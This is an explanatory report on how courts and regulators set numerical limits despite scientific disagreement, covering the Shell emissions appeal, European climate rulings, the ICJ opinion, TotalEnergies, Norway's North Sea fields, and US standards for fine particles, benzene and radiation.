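Shell produces only about a third of the oil and gas behind its customers' emissions, and it buys the rest from other producers and resells it. The 2021 order let Shell decide how to comply, so Shell could have stopped reselling some of that fuel. Its reported emissions would have fallen, but the producers could have sold the same fuel to the same customers through another trader.

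Richard Druce, an economist for Shell, compared this with the collapse of the energy trader Enron in 2001, which affected the spot market for oil for only a few months before others took over its trade. Milieudefensie objected that Shell's trading arm is harder to replace, since it also runs tankers, refineries and storage terminals and lends money to independent producers. The judges replied that the order did not require Shell to close these services, and that a new seller could hire them, if necessary from Shell.

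Milieudefensie's experts also cited research on what would happen if the United States stopped issuing licences to extract fossil fuels. For every 100 units the country no longer produced, the world would consume 20 to 60 fewer, because other producers would replace only part of the loss. The judges thought this a poor guide to the effect of an order against Shell, because a limit on a whole country's production is much larger than a limit on one company's sales, and the market can absorb a sales limit more easily.

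In *Urgenda*, the Supreme Court of the Netherlands had said that no reduction is negligible. The Hague Court of Appeal agreed, but saw no proof that there would be any reduction. The distinction is fair, because a Dutch power station that burns less coal emits less, even if others partly offset the reduction, whereas the same fuel may still be burned if a trader passes a contract to a competitor.

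Shell's scope 3 emissions fell by 26 per cent between 2019 and 2023, already more than the smallest cut Milieudefensie had requested for 2030. Emissions from the fuel Shell produced itself fell fastest, because Shell had sold production businesses. If an oilfield keeps producing under its new owner, the sale lowers the seller's reported emissions without reducing total emissions.

The argument is weaker against limits on production. The judges accepted that cutting production may reduce emissions, and thought it plausible that the world will have to restrict the supply of fossil fuels as well as the demand. Milieudefensie lost partly because of how the 2021 order was drafted, and it had not appealed against the freedom the order gave Shell.

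### The arguments before the Supreme Court

Milieudefensie took the case to the Supreme Court of the Netherlands, which heard it on 22 May 2026. As in *Urgenda*, the justices do not reassess the expert reports.

Fruytier and Cox argue that the appeal judges changed their method halfway through. The judges drew on human rights, the case law on hazardous negligence, non-binding texts and general principles to decide that Shell has a duty, but demanded scientific consensus on an exact percentage when deciding how much that duty requires. The lawyers regard whether a duty exists and what it requires as one question, which courts should answer from the same sources.

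*Urgenda* gives this argument some support. Scientists had not agreed on an exact figure in that case either, and the bottom of their range became binding mainly because states had endorsed the range. If the courts had strictly required scientists to agree on one number, Urgenda would probably have lost too.

The appeal judges did examine their other sources, so the charge that they forgot them is a little unfair. These included Race to Zero, a campaign that asks companies to aim for a cut of 50 per cent by 2030, and a United Nations expert report that recommended at least as much. The judges decided that neither amounted to a hard standard for every company, partly because Race to Zero itself refers to a company's "fair share". The OECD's guidelines for multinational companies ask that emissions be consistent with international temperature goals but don't set a percentage. Milieudefensie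 had nothing quite like the conference resolutions in which states had given a range for developed countries.

The lawyers then explain how legal principles could narrow the scenarios. They would discount any that assume unachievable cuts in developing countries or rely on highly uncertain technology, because these endanger the people whom the duty protects and shift the burden to later generations. Scenarios that distribute the burden more fairly, they say, give cuts close to or above 45 per cent. Even the scenarios most favourable to the oil and gas sector give about 30 per cent, which they consider the least a court may require of Shell.

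There is a precedent for discarding scenarios in *Urgenda*, where the courts would not let the state rely on paths that assumed large-scale removal of carbon dioxide from the air. That case also used the idea of a minimum, which points to a gap in the appeal judgment. The judges treated the spread as a reason to order nothing, without considering whether its lower end could serve as a minimum. Milieudefensie's last fallback, 25 per cent, was below every figure in its table.

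The proposed minimum, however, has weaker support than the one in *Urgenda*, where neither side disputed that the IPCC had published a range starting at 25 per cent. The 30 per cent figure for oil and gas depends partly on a recalculation that Shell contests, and the IEA's 2021 figure for gas was only 18 per cent. The 30 per cent figure also describes the whole sector, so a court would still have to explain why Shell should match the sector's average.

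Shell published its position on the day of the hearing. It agrees that climate change requires urgent action and that it has a role in this, but says a reduction order has no legal basis, would be ineffective and would create conflicting rules across Europe. It says Milieudefensie is "effectively asking the courts to design climate policy". Its lawyer Freerk Vermeulen told the justices that regulating emissions is a task for governments, according to Terra Daily.

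Milieudefensie has to win on both the percentage and the effect of an order, because the appeal judges treated the lack of effect as a separate ground for refusing one. Cox told the Supreme Court that an order would lower the Shell group's emissions, since the parent company decides what the group sells. The appeal judges had questioned whether global emissions would fall too, not whether Shell's would.

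Before the justices decide, the court's law officers give them an advisory opinion, as they did in *Urgenda*. Milieudefensie's *Shell’s contradictions and our response* gives the end of 2026 as the expected date for the opinion, while Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, allows for the first quarter of 2027. There was no news of the opinion by early December 2026. Chambers expects the judgment in the second or third quarter of 2027, which would leave Shell about three and a half years to meet any target for 2030.

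### Dividing a total

Even if scientists and governments agreed that the world must cut emissions by 45 per cent, a court would still need a rule for dividing that cut among companies. Similarly, if experts on frontier AI agreed on how much risk the world could accept from all AI models together, a judge could not work out from that figure alone how much risk a single developer may create.

Legislators can cap total emissions and make companies buy allowances at auction, as they do under the EU's emissions trading system. Nobody then has to work out Shell's correct share, because each company decides how many allowances to buy at the going price. A judge hearing a dispute between two parties cannot set up such a market.

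Milieudefensie has since found a claim that depends less on percentages. In April 2026 it began a new case to stop Shell from opening new oil and gas fields. Shell has stakes in 700 undeveloped fields, according to *Klimaklage in den Niederlanden*, a report in the German newspaper taz. In the IEA's net zero scenario, the world needs no new fields with long lead times, so every company's share of them is also zero. The new claim also concerns production, where the appeal judges had been more willing to believe that a limit could work. They had remarked that Shell's planned investments in new fields might conflict with its duty of care, though they did not have to decide the point. According to Manifest, Shell answers that other producers would develop the same resources.

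## What have other courts taken from climate science?

Judges outside the Netherlands have relied on much the same IPCC findings as the courts in *Urgenda* and the Shell case. The Brussels Court of Appeal used them to support a percentage cut in emissions. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court examined a budget of remaining emissions but would not enforce it as an exact limit. Most of the other courts discussed here either ordered nothing or told a state or company to calculate, plan or assess something without setting an amount.

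Eckes (2025), in *Climate Constitutionalisation in Europe*, examined nineteen European cases in which claimants wanted a state to cut its total emissions. Judges often reasoned as in *Urgenda*, using climate science and non-binding political commitments to interpret human rights. European states share the same human rights convention and the same science, so lawyers can easily reuse an argument that worked in a neighbouring country, but the results still vary a good deal.

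### A percentage in Belgium

The association Klimaatzaak sued Belgium's federal government and its three regions. In 2021 a Brussels court agreed that the authorities had done too little, but it refused to order any emissions cuts because of the separation of powers. Linklaters' *Brussels Court of Appeal condemns the Belgian State* reports that on appeal the association asked for a cut of at least 61 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030, with a penalty of €1 million for each month of delay.

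On 30 November 2023, the Brussels Court of Appeal ordered Belgium's federal authority and the Flemish and Brussels regions to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 55 per cent. Clifford Chance's *Brussels Court of Appeal orders Belgian State to reduce GHG emissions* (2023) explains that the court considered this the minimum for effective climate action and held that the separation of powers did not prevent the order. Verfassungsblog's *The Belgian Climate Case* (2023) reports that the judges found all three authorities in breach of Articles 2 and 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights and of their duty of care. They did not find Wallonia, the third region, in breach.

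The Brussels judges did the same, according to a case summary by Arthur and Ravinthran (2024), and Eckes adds that international commitments helped them set the minimum. The 55 per cent figure was also politically familiar, since the European Union had adopted it as its 2030 target.

Enforcement has been slower. *Climate Litigation, Separation of Powers and Federalism à la Belge* describes how the appeal judges in Belgium's Klimaatzaak case decided to monitor compliance themselves. They postponed deciding on penalties until they had official emissions figures for 2020 to 2024, according to University College Cork's *VZW Klimaatzaak v Kingdom of Belgium & Others*. In August 2025 the case was still pending before the Court of Cassation, Belgium's highest civil court.

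### A carbon budget in Germany

The German case, *Neubauer*, concerned the Federal Climate Change Act of 2019, which already contained the Belgian percentage. The Act required Germany to cut emissions by at least 55 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030 and set yearly emission limits for each sector until then. People from Germany, Bangladesh and Nepal complained that this was too little. The Federal Constitutional Court, in its *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021), unanimously let the 55 per cent stand but found the Act unconstitutional because it lacked adequate rules for the years after 2030.

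The judges took the temperature limit from the Act, in which parliament had referred to the Paris Agreement's goal of keeping warming well below 2°C and preferably to 1.5°C. They held parliament to that goal until it openly adopted another. They did not choose a limit themselves because, in their view, courts should not in principle turn the constitution's general duty to protect the environment into a figure in degrees or tonnes.

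To compare the Act with a temperature limit, the judges had to convert degrees into tonnes of carbon dioxide. Warming rises roughly in line with the total carbon dioxide people have emitted, so scientists can estimate the remaining carbon budget, which is how much more the world can emit before it passes a given limit. For a 67 per cent chance of staying within the limit, the IPCC put the world's budget from 2018 onwards at 420 gigatonnes (billion tonnes) for 1.5°C and 1,170 gigatonnes for 2°C. The German Advisory Council on the Environment, an expert body, then used Germany's 1.1 per cent share of the world's population to calculate a national budget of 6.7 gigatonnes from 2020 onwards, for a 67 per cent chance of staying below 1.75°C.

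The Act allowed about 7 gigatonnes of greenhouse gases up to 2030. Carbon dioxide makes up about 88 per cent of German emissions, so a little over 6 of those gigatonnes would count against the budget. That would leave less than 1 gigatonne of the budget, which the judges thought would barely last another year at the emission levels expected for 2031.

The uncertainties were large, however. The IPCC warned that the climate's response to emissions could change the global budget by 400 gigatonnes in either direction, which is nearly the whole budget for 1.5°C. Uncertainty about past warming could change it by 250, and so could future emissions of other gases. Emissions from wetlands and thawing permafrost might reduce it by up to 100. The Advisory Council had also chosen to divide the budget by population, although other formulas were possible and the constitution prescribes none.

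The judges rejected the federal government's argument that nobody could draw conclusions from figures this uncertain, because the true budget might just as well be smaller than 6.7 gigatonnes. They held that parliament must take sufficiently reliable signs of serious or irreversible harm into account, even without full scientific certainty. But they refused to use 6.7 gigatonnes as an exact standard. The emissions the Act allowed up to 2030 would nearly exhaust that budget without exceeding it, and given the margins of error, this was not enough to make those amounts unconstitutional.

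The judges rejected the rules for later years, which they could assess without an exact budget. Whatever the budget's size, heavy use before 2030 would leave much less for afterwards. Almost everything people do still causes some emissions, so sudden, steep cuts in the 2030s could restrict nearly every freedom that the constitution protects. Parliament therefore had to plan the later cuts early enough for people and businesses to develop alternatives, but the Act only required the government to set further yearly amounts in 2025. The judges gave parliament until the end of 2022 to enact better rules, and required it to set the later amounts itself or at least the criteria for them.

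Buser (2021), in *Of Carbon Budgets, Factual Uncertainties, and Intergenerational Equity*, found the order rather limited for such an innovative decision and attributed this to uncertainty about the carbon budget. The order was indeed limited, since the judges let the 55 per cent target stand even though they suspected it had originally been designed for a limit of 2°C. But they used an uncertain estimate well in their reasoning about later years, because they relied on a conclusion that holds across most of the range. According to International IDEA's *Neubauer et al. v Germany (Federal Constitutional Court, 2021)*, environmental groups and 55,000 citizens have since sued again, arguing that a later government weakened the Act.

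### A duty to quantify

The European Court of Human Rights first found a state in breach of the Convention over climate change on 9 April 2024, when it held in *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland* that Switzerland had violated Article 8. An association of older Swiss women had brought the case. The Tribunal judiciaire de Paris (2026), a French court that drew on the judgment, summarised that Switzerland had failed to put the necessary measures in place and apply them effectively.

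The Strasbourg judges left states little freedom to decide whether to pursue carbon neutrality or how seriously to do so, but wide freedom to choose the means, such as a fuel tax or a ban on oil heating. A state must set a date for neutrality and a carbon budget up to that date, or an equivalent measure of its future emissions. It must also set interim targets and keep them up to date using the best available evidence. Switzerland argued that there was no established method for calculating a national carbon budget, but the judges were not persuaded and cited the German decision.

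In *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights gave states little discretion over their climate aims, but it did not calculate a carbon budget for Switzerland or order a percentage cut in emissions. A state that publishes a weak budget has a better defence than one that publishes none, though it also gives its critics a number to attack. States have wide discretion over how they meet their aims, which limits what claimants can obtain. In *Fliegenschnee v Austria* (2025), applicants failed to secure a ban on fossil fuel sales in Austria, which is one of many possible ways to cut emissions.

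### The International Court of Justice

The United Nations General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice (ICJ) what international law requires of states on climate change, and the court answered on 23 July 2025. The Paris Agreement includes two temperature limits as a compromise, and 1.5°C is the more ambitious one. The ICJ treated 1.5°C as the goal to pursue because states had since agreed on it as the main goal, based on the science in IPCC reports.

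The ICJ also found a duty in customary international law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a particular treaty. As the Tribunal judiciaire de Paris summarised it, states must act with due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate, using all the means at their disposal and according to their capabilities. The ICJ named no percentage for any state. Due diligence is a standard of conduct, so a state does not breach it just because the world passes 1.5°C, but it may do so by making plans that ignore what the best available science, chiefly the IPCC's reports, shows to be necessary.

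An ICJ advisory opinion answers a legal question from a United Nations body and, unlike a judgment in a dispute between states, binds no one. But the treaties and customary rules it interprets do bind states, so a national judge who finds the interpretation convincing can apply it in an ordinary case. The Paris court cited the opinion when it decided that a French statute on corporate conduct covers climate risks.

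### TotalEnergies and its customers' emissions

That statute, the 2017 duty of vigilance law, requires large French companies to publish and carry out a plan to prevent serious harm to people and the environment. Four associations and the City of Paris wanted the oil company TotalEnergies to follow one of the IPCC's 1.5°C pathways or, failing that, the International Energy Agency's path to net zero. Quell and Corbet (2026) report in *Paris court gives French oil company TotalEnergies 6 months* that the claimants sought cuts of 37 per cent in oil production and 25 per cent in gas production by 2030.

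On 25 June 2026 the court ordered TotalEnergies to add its scope 3 emissions, mainly those from customers burning its fuel, to the plan within six months, along with measures to address them. It did not set a numerical target. The judges held that the legislature had left the choice of measures to companies, so a court had no power under this law to set one. They therefore did not need to decide whether the company was right to argue, much as Shell did, that there is no consensus on the path an individual company should follow.

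The emissions missing from the plan were about ten times larger than those in it. TotalEnergies reported 34 million tonnes from its own operations in 2024 and 342 million in scope 3, which it expected to rise to around 400 million by 2030. Its aim of carbon neutrality by 2050 covered only the 34 million tonnes. The Tribunal judiciaire de Paris' *Jugement du 25 juin 2026* (2026), a press summary, explains that judges may check whether a company's measures are reasonable, concrete and suited to the risks it has identified. At the next hearing, on 21 January 2027, the claimants could therefore argue that the measures are inadequate for 342 million tonnes. This may bring the judges quite close to assessing the company's level of ambition, though they cannot prescribe one.

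TotalEnergies (2026) at first noted "with satisfaction" that the court had rejected the demands for production cuts. It then appealed, arguing that the law does not cover climate change or what customers do. The order applies during the appeal, according to Offshore's *TotalEnergies appeals Paris court ruling on climate change obligations*.

### Norway's North Sea fields

On 13 November 2026, the Supreme Court of Norway ruled on a challenge by Greenpeace and Young Friends of the Earth Norway to the government's approval of the Breidablikk, Tyrving and Yggdrasil developments. Officials had assessed the emissions from producing the oil and gas but not those from customers burning it. Offshore Energy's *Europe sends mixed signals on fossil fuels* (2026) reports that all eleven judges held that European law on environmental impact assessment requires an assessment of both.

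They also held, by six votes to five, that an assessment must include the combined emissions of other existing and approved projects on the Norwegian continental shelf. They unanimously agreed that it need not describe the specific consequences of the resulting warming. The government therefore has to report the tonnes of emissions, which are fairly easy to calculate, without having to trace them to particular floods or heatwaves. Green (2026), in *Two-And-A-Half Steps Forward and Two Steps Back*, saw the judgment as both advancing and setting back open and accountable decision-making.

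The court declared the approvals invalid and told the energy ministry to reconsider them properly, but set no limit on emissions or production. The licences did not automatically lapse, because the companies holding them were not parties to the case. Little, Pedersen and colleagues report in *Campaigners hail landmark Norway ruling against oil licences* that energy minister Terje Aasland stressed work at the fields did not have to stop. The ministry could presumably approve the same fields again after a full assessment.

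### Courts that refused

In 2020 the same Norwegian court declined, by eleven votes to four, to annul licences for oil exploration in the Arctic. The four dissenters would have annulled them because officials had not considered future global emissions, according to The Maritime Executive's *Norway's Supreme Court Rules in Favor of Arctic Drilling* (2020). The 2026 majority took a view of assessments similar to the dissenters', although its case concerned production, for which the government can estimate the quantities better.

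*Juliana v United States* is a clearer refusal. Twenty-one young Americans argued that their government had violated their constitutional rights by promoting fossil fuels, and asked the court to order a government plan for phasing out emissions. In January 2020 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against them two to one. The majority accepted that fossil fuels were causing dangerous warming and that the government had long known of the risk. But it held that federal judges could not design or supervise such a plan, so the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue, and more evidence about the climate would not have helped them. The German judges later cited this judgment, alongside *Urgenda*, for the principle that a state cannot excuse itself by pointing to other countries' emissions.

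### From the same science to different duties

| Court and case | Scientific input | What became binding | Who was bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brussels Court of Appeal, *Klimaatzaak* (2023) | Climate science on the cuts needed | A cut of at least 55% by 2030 | Belgian federal authority, Flemish and Brussels regions |
| German Federal Constitutional Court, *Neubauer* (2021) | Carbon budget of 6.7 gigatonnes | Adequate rules for cuts after 2030 | German parliament |
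| European Court of Human Rights, *KlimaSeniorinnen* (2024) | IPCC findings, including carbon budgets | A duty to quantify emissions and set interim targets | Switzerland |
| ICJ, advisory opinion (2025) | IPCC findings on 1.5°C | Nothing by the opinion itself | Nobody directly |
| Tribunal judiciaire de Paris, TotalEnergies (2026) | Link between extracting fuel and burning it | Scope 3 emissions and measures in the company's plan | TotalEnergies |
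| Supreme Court of Norway, North Sea Fields (2026) | Emissions from burning the oil and gas | A full assessment before approval | Norwegian energy ministry |
| Ninth Circuit, *Juliana* (2020) | Evidence that fossil fuels cause dangerous warming | Nothing | Nobody |

Only the Belgian order contains a percentage. The order is addressed to governments, and the percentage matches a target that governments had already adopted. The other binding results are duties to plan, calculate or assess. All these courts accepted the main scientific findings, so the difference depends more on whether states or a legislature had already chosen a number, and on what the law allowed the judges to order. The Norwegian case is weaker evidence for this pattern because the claimants asked only for a declaration that the approvals were invalid.

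The courts also needed different amounts of expert agreement. To require an assessment of an oilfield, a judge needs experts to agree that people will burn the oil and on roughly how much carbon dioxide this will release. To set a percentage cut in emissions, a judge also needs experts to agree on how to divide the global total, and the Shell claim failed because they did not.

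## How do regulators pick one number when experts disagree?

Most judges in the climate cases would not choose a percentage that no government or legislature had already adopted. Regulatory agencies regularly choose numbers because legislatures order them to, often while their own advisers disagree. US agencies have set limits this way for decades on fine particles in the air, benzene in workplaces and radiation from nuclear sites.

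### Fine particles in outdoor air

Fine particles, known as PM2.5, are less than 2.5 micrometres across, much thinner than a human hair. They come from wildfires, dust, farming, vehicles and burning fuel, and they aggravate asthma and contribute to heart attacks. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) first set an annual standard for them in 1997, at 15 micrograms per cubic metre of air. It lowered the standard to 12 micrograms in 2013 and to 9 in 2024, according to the Kentucky Attorney General's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, filed by states that oppose the current standard.

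The Clean Air Act sets out what an air quality standard must achieve but leaves the figure to the head of the EPA, the administrator. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that reviews national air rules, explains the procedure in *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. EPA* (2026). The EPA first publishes a review of the latest science on the pollutant. The administrator then sets the standard at a level the administrator judges "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety". The EPA must thoroughly review both the science and the standard at least every five years. An independent group, the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, also reviews them and recommends changes. The administrator may depart from the committee's advice but must explain any important difference.

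The standard applies to the air over an area. If the annual average, taken over three years, exceeds the standard, the state must plan how to bring it down. That plan determines what a particular factory has to do.

### How much choice Congress may hand over

Scientists have found no harmless level of fine particles, and a standard of zero would shut down much of the economy, so the words "requisite to protect the public health" don't by themselves lead to a number. Opponents of the 1997 standards argued that Congress had therefore handed its lawmaking power to the EPA, which the US Constitution forbids. The appeals court largely agreed in 1999, because it could see no principle for deciding how strict the standards should be.

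In *Whitman v American Trucking Associations* (2001), all nine justices of the US Supreme Court rejected this argument. Justice Antonin Scalia read "requisite" as meaning sufficient but no more than necessary, and held that Congress need not specify how much of a harm is too much. The justices also held that the EPA may not consider costs when it sets these standards.

Most people would stop short of zero pollution because reaching it would cost too much, but the EPA administrator is barred from considering costs and cannot give that reason. In practice, administrators have usually looked for the lowest pollution level at which good studies show harm and set the standard a little below it. They can then say that the evidence below that level is too uncertain to make a stricter standard necessary.

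### A standard without enough explanation

In 2006 the EPA kept its annual standard for fine particle pollution at 15 micrograms per cubic meter, although its advisory committee had recommended 13 to 14. In *American Farm Bureau Federation v EPA* (2009), the appeals court held that the EPA had not adequately explained why 15 micrograms would protect the public, including children and other vulnerable people, with a margin of safety. The court did not choose another number. It sent the standard back to the EPA and left it in force while the agency reconsidered.

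The committee's recommendation did not bind the EPA, but the judges could compare the agency's explanation with it. A court that reviews an agency's reasons this way does not have to decide whether 13 is better than 14. The EPA eventually chose 12, which was stricter than either.

### From 12 micrograms to 9

By 2020 the committee had split. Some members wanted to keep the standard at 12 micrograms because they thought the link between fine particles and deaths was still too uncertain. Others pointed to studies that found harm in places where the air already met the standard. The administrator sided with the first group. He averaged the mean pollution levels in the main studies, got 13.5 micrograms, and noted that the existing standard was below that.

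After a change of president, the EPA reviewed newer studies and the committee met again. This time every member thought 12 micrograms too high. The majority recommended 8 to 10, and a minority thought 10 to 11 would be enough. The new administrator, Michael Regan, chose 9. He started from 9.3 micrograms, the lowest mean in any of the key American studies, and went slightly below it.

New evidence accounts for only part of the change from 12 to 9. The 9.3 figure came from a recent study, but Regan also interpreted the older studies differently. A regulator who averages the studies gives weight to those done in dirtier air, while one who sets the limit below the lowest figure treats every study as a warning. Both methods are defensible, and more health research would not show which one a regulator should use.

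Regan had also dismissed the previous committee in 2021 and appointed a new one, which makes the new committee's unanimity less impressive. But two members served on both committees, and one of them had supported 12 micrograms in the earlier review before changing position.

Industry groups argued in court that the EPA should have picked 10 micrograms, the one value that both the majority and the minority had endorsed. They also cited the EPA's own analysis. Regulators apply the standard to the most polluted monitor in an area, and most residents breathe cleaner air than the air at that monitor. The EPA had accepted that a standard 15 to 18 per cent above the lowest study mean, or 10.7 to 11.0 micrograms, would generally keep exposures below the levels with the strongest evidence of harm. Regan answered that people who live near the most polluted monitor need protection too. The D.C. Circuit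 found this reasonable but accepted that the same evidence might have supported a different standard.

In *Urgenda*, the Dutch courts took the least demanding value in the range. If the EPA had done the same, it would have chosen 11 micrograms, the weakest standard that any committee member supported. The EPA could be stricter because Congress had asked for the administrator's judgment, and judges only had to check that Regan had considered the relevant evidence and explained his conclusion.

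This deference has survived *Loper Bright Enterprises v Raimondo* (2024), under which federal judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. They must still respect a statute that clearly gives an agency a choice. In the air case, the D.C. Circuit decided for itself what the Clean Air Act allows and then deferred to the EPA on the choice of 9 micrograms.

### An agency that changed its mind

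In November 2025, under President Trump, the EPA asked the court to strike down its own standard. Vargas (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA’s 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*, explains that winning would have let the agency avoid a new rulemaking, in which it must publish a proposal and take comments. The EPA now argued that it should have considered costs and that the Act required a thorough review of the science before any revision, even one made before the five-year deadline.

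The judges unanimously rejected this argument on 26 June 2026. They held that the EPA must do the thorough review every five years but may act sooner on the studies that matter most, because otherwise it could not respond promptly when the science changes. The EPA under President Biden had estimated that the standard would prevent 4,500 premature deaths, while a spokeswoman in 2025 put its cost at hundreds of millions of dollars or more, as AP (2026) reported. The judges followed *Whitman* on costs, so neither the old leadership nor the new could use the cost estimate to set the standard.

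The opposing states have since asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. They argue that evidence becomes less certain and compliance more expensive as a standard falls, so the EPA should have to conduct a fuller review before adopting a stricter one. The premise is plausible, since researchers have fewer people to study in very clean air. But accepting the argument would slow the EPA in tightening a standard just when new studies had reduced the uncertainty. *Industry asks Supreme Court to scuttle Biden soot standards* (Chemnick, 2026) reports that industry groups filed their own petition in August. No decision on either petition had been reported by early December 2026.

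The standard of 9 micrograms therefore remains law, but it has had little practical effect so far because the EPA must first identify the areas that exceed it. A federal judge in California ordered the agency to do so by 6 February 2027, according to *Court Orders EPA to Implement National Soot Standard* (2026), a press release from the Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group. Lotshaw's *EPA Appeals Order To Determine Soot Standard Compliance* (2026) reports that the EPA is appealing that order too.

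### Benzene and the significant risk

Benzene, a chemical in petrol and many industrial processes, causes leukaemia at high exposures. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the permitted level in workplace air from 10 parts per million (ppm) to 1 ppm. It had little direct evidence about people exposed to 10 ppm or less, so it applied its general policy on carcinogens, which was to assume that no level was safe unless someone could show otherwise, and to set the lowest limit that industry could feasibly meet.

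An appeals court struck the limit down, and in July 1980 the U.S. Supreme Court agreed by five votes to four, though no single opinion won a majority. A law journal comment, *The Significant Risk Test and OSHA's Attempts to Regulate Toxic Substances*, called the result "lengthy and confusing". Justice John Paul Stevens wrote the leading opinion in the case, *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*, and three other justices joined all or most of it. Justice William Rehnquist cast the fifth vote for a different reason. He thought Congress had left OSHA too much choice, an argument much like the one that failed in *Whitman* two decades later.

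Stevens held that the law requires workplaces to be safe, but not free of all risk. Before OSHA could lower the existing limit of 10 ppm, it therefore had to show, with substantial evidence, that long-term exposure at that level more likely than not presents a significant risk of material harm to health. OSHA had not tried to show this, because its policy left it to industry to prove that a level was safe.

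Stevens gave two examples to explain "significant". If a drink of chlorinated water carried a one in a billion chance of fatal cancer, the risk clearly could not be significant. If regularly breathing petrol vapour that was 2 per cent benzene carried a one in a thousand chance of death, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant and act to reduce it. The second risk is a million times the first, and Stevens left OSHA to decide where between them a risk becomes significant.

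The plurality did not require OSHA to have anything close to scientific certainty. OSHA could interpret the data cautiously and risk protecting workers too much, as long as a body of reputable scientific thought supported its assumptions. An agency could presumably meet that test with a respectable minority view.

The four dissenters thought even this was too much to ask. In his dissent in *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*, Marshall accused the plurality of ignoring the statute's plain meaning. He argued that when nobody can yet measure a risk, requiring proof that it is significant leaves workers to bear the uncertainty.

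OSHA then did the calculation and in 1987 adopted the 1 ppm limit again. It estimated that a working lifetime at 10 ppm would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per thousand workers, and that 1 ppm would cause about 10. So the proof Stevens wanted was possible, and the estimated risk at 10 ppm was nearly a hundred times his example of a significant risk. But employers could lawfully expose workers to 10 ppm in the meantime. Even at the new limit, the estimated risk was about ten times his example, but OSHA thought a lower limit was not feasible.

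The one in a thousand figure has lasted longer than its author probably intended. According to an online law casebook published by H2O, OSHA came to use it as a benchmark for significant risk and tried to fit all its later rules to the plurality's language on risk and proof.

### Radiation and the straight line

US rules limit nuclear workers to 5 rem of radiation a year from their work, and members of the public to 0.1 rem a year from a licensed site. (A rem measures dose adjusted for its likely effect on the body.) Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026) quotes David Brenner, director of a radiation research centre at Columbia University, as saying that nobody really disputes that high doses cause cancer. Scientists disagree about whether doses near the legal limits also cause it.

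The limits rest on the linear no-threshold model, in which the extra risk of cancer is proportional to the dose and no dose is entirely safe:

extra risk = *k* × dose

The constant *k* comes largely from data on people who received much higher doses, especially the survivors of the atomic bombs in Japan. The US National Academies estimated in 2006 that 10 rem would cause cancer in about one person in 100, which makes *k* about 0.001 per rem. The model then gives an extra cancer risk of one in 200 for a worker who receives 5 rem, and one in 10,000 for a member of the public who receives 0.1 rem.

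Researchers can hardly test the second figure. If 10,000 people each receive 0.1 rem, the model predicts one extra cancer among them. But about 40 per cent of Americans develop cancer at some point, so around 4,000 of these people would have it anyway, and chance alone could easily move that total up or down by 50. To distinguish the extra cancers from chance with reasonable confidence, a study would need roughly 100 million people, even if researchers knew the normal cancer rate exactly.

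Some scientists think the body repairs the damage from small doses, so harm begins only above a threshold. If they are right, the straight line exaggerates the danger. Others think the line is about right, or even too low in places. Data on people exposed to very low doses are unlikely to settle this soon.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission still needed a number when it last overhauled its radiation rules in 1991. It largely adopted recommendations that an international expert commission had made in 1977. It set the dose limit for workers so that their risk of dying from radiation-induced cancer would roughly match the risk of death in other industries. The model converted doses into risks, but the regulator had to judge how much risk was acceptable, and it did so by comparison with other jobs. Someone who fully accepted the model could still have argued for a lower or higher limit, such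 as 2 or 8 rem.

The commission also required its licensees to keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable" below the limits, a principle known as ALARA. This follows from the model, because if every dose carries some risk, so does a dose just under the limit. ALARA resembles a duty of care and does not specify a number.

### Revisiting the model since 2025

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider both the linear no-threshold model of radiation risk and the principle of keeping doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), which the order said "lack sound scientific basis", and to consider fixed limits instead. *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (Zhang, 2026) reported that the Department of Energy removed ALARA from its own rules later in 2025 without a public rulemaking. The commission's proposal, published in July 2026, would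 keep the model and the main dose limits but drop ALARA.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission said it kept its straight-line model of radiation risk because no alternative had enough scientific support and was ready for regulators to use, though it conceded that newer biology complicates the model. It also considered declaring doses below some value categorically safe, but decided that the evidence did not support this, according to Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026). The lack of consensus therefore protected the existing model. If the commission had needed positive agreement to keep it, the limits would have become hard to defend long ago.

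The commission's chairman, Ho Nieh, compared ALARA to a rule that tells drivers to stay under 55 miles per hour and also to drive as slowly as they reasonably can. The proposal replaces ALARA with a series of thresholds. Above 0.1 rem a year, a worker must have radiation training, and above 0.5 rem, the employer must monitor the worker's dose. The dose limit remains 5 rem, although the proposal would allow higher doses in special cases.

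Employers could also decline to add protection below 5 rem if it cost too much. The proposal gives $5,200 per rem avoided, per person, as an example of a reasonable cost. With the National Academies' risk estimate, that comes to about $5.2 million for each cancer prevented. This calculation requires a model of harm at low doses, so the commission still depends on the straight-line model even though it would let employers do less to reduce those doses.

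Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, expects companies to lose their incentive to keep doses well below the limits. The nuclear industry's trade association denies this, and WTOP News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (2026) notes that high-dose areas are expensive to work in anyway. Lyman's worry seems reasonable, though how far doses would rise is hard to predict. The benefit looks small. In its draft analysis, the NRC expects the whole proposal to save industry about $9.5 million a year, which is little for a sector whose reactors cost billions, though the commission says it could not quantify every saving. The rule could take effect in early 2027.

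### Where the regulators needed agreement

These regulators could set limits before experts agreed on a number. The EPA kept its annual fine-particle limit at 12 micrograms per cubic meter in 2020 and lowered it to 9 in 2024, though its advisory committee was divided both times. OSHA needed reputable scientific support for its assumptions, but not consensus. Radiation limits have stayed in force through decades of argument about the model they are based on.

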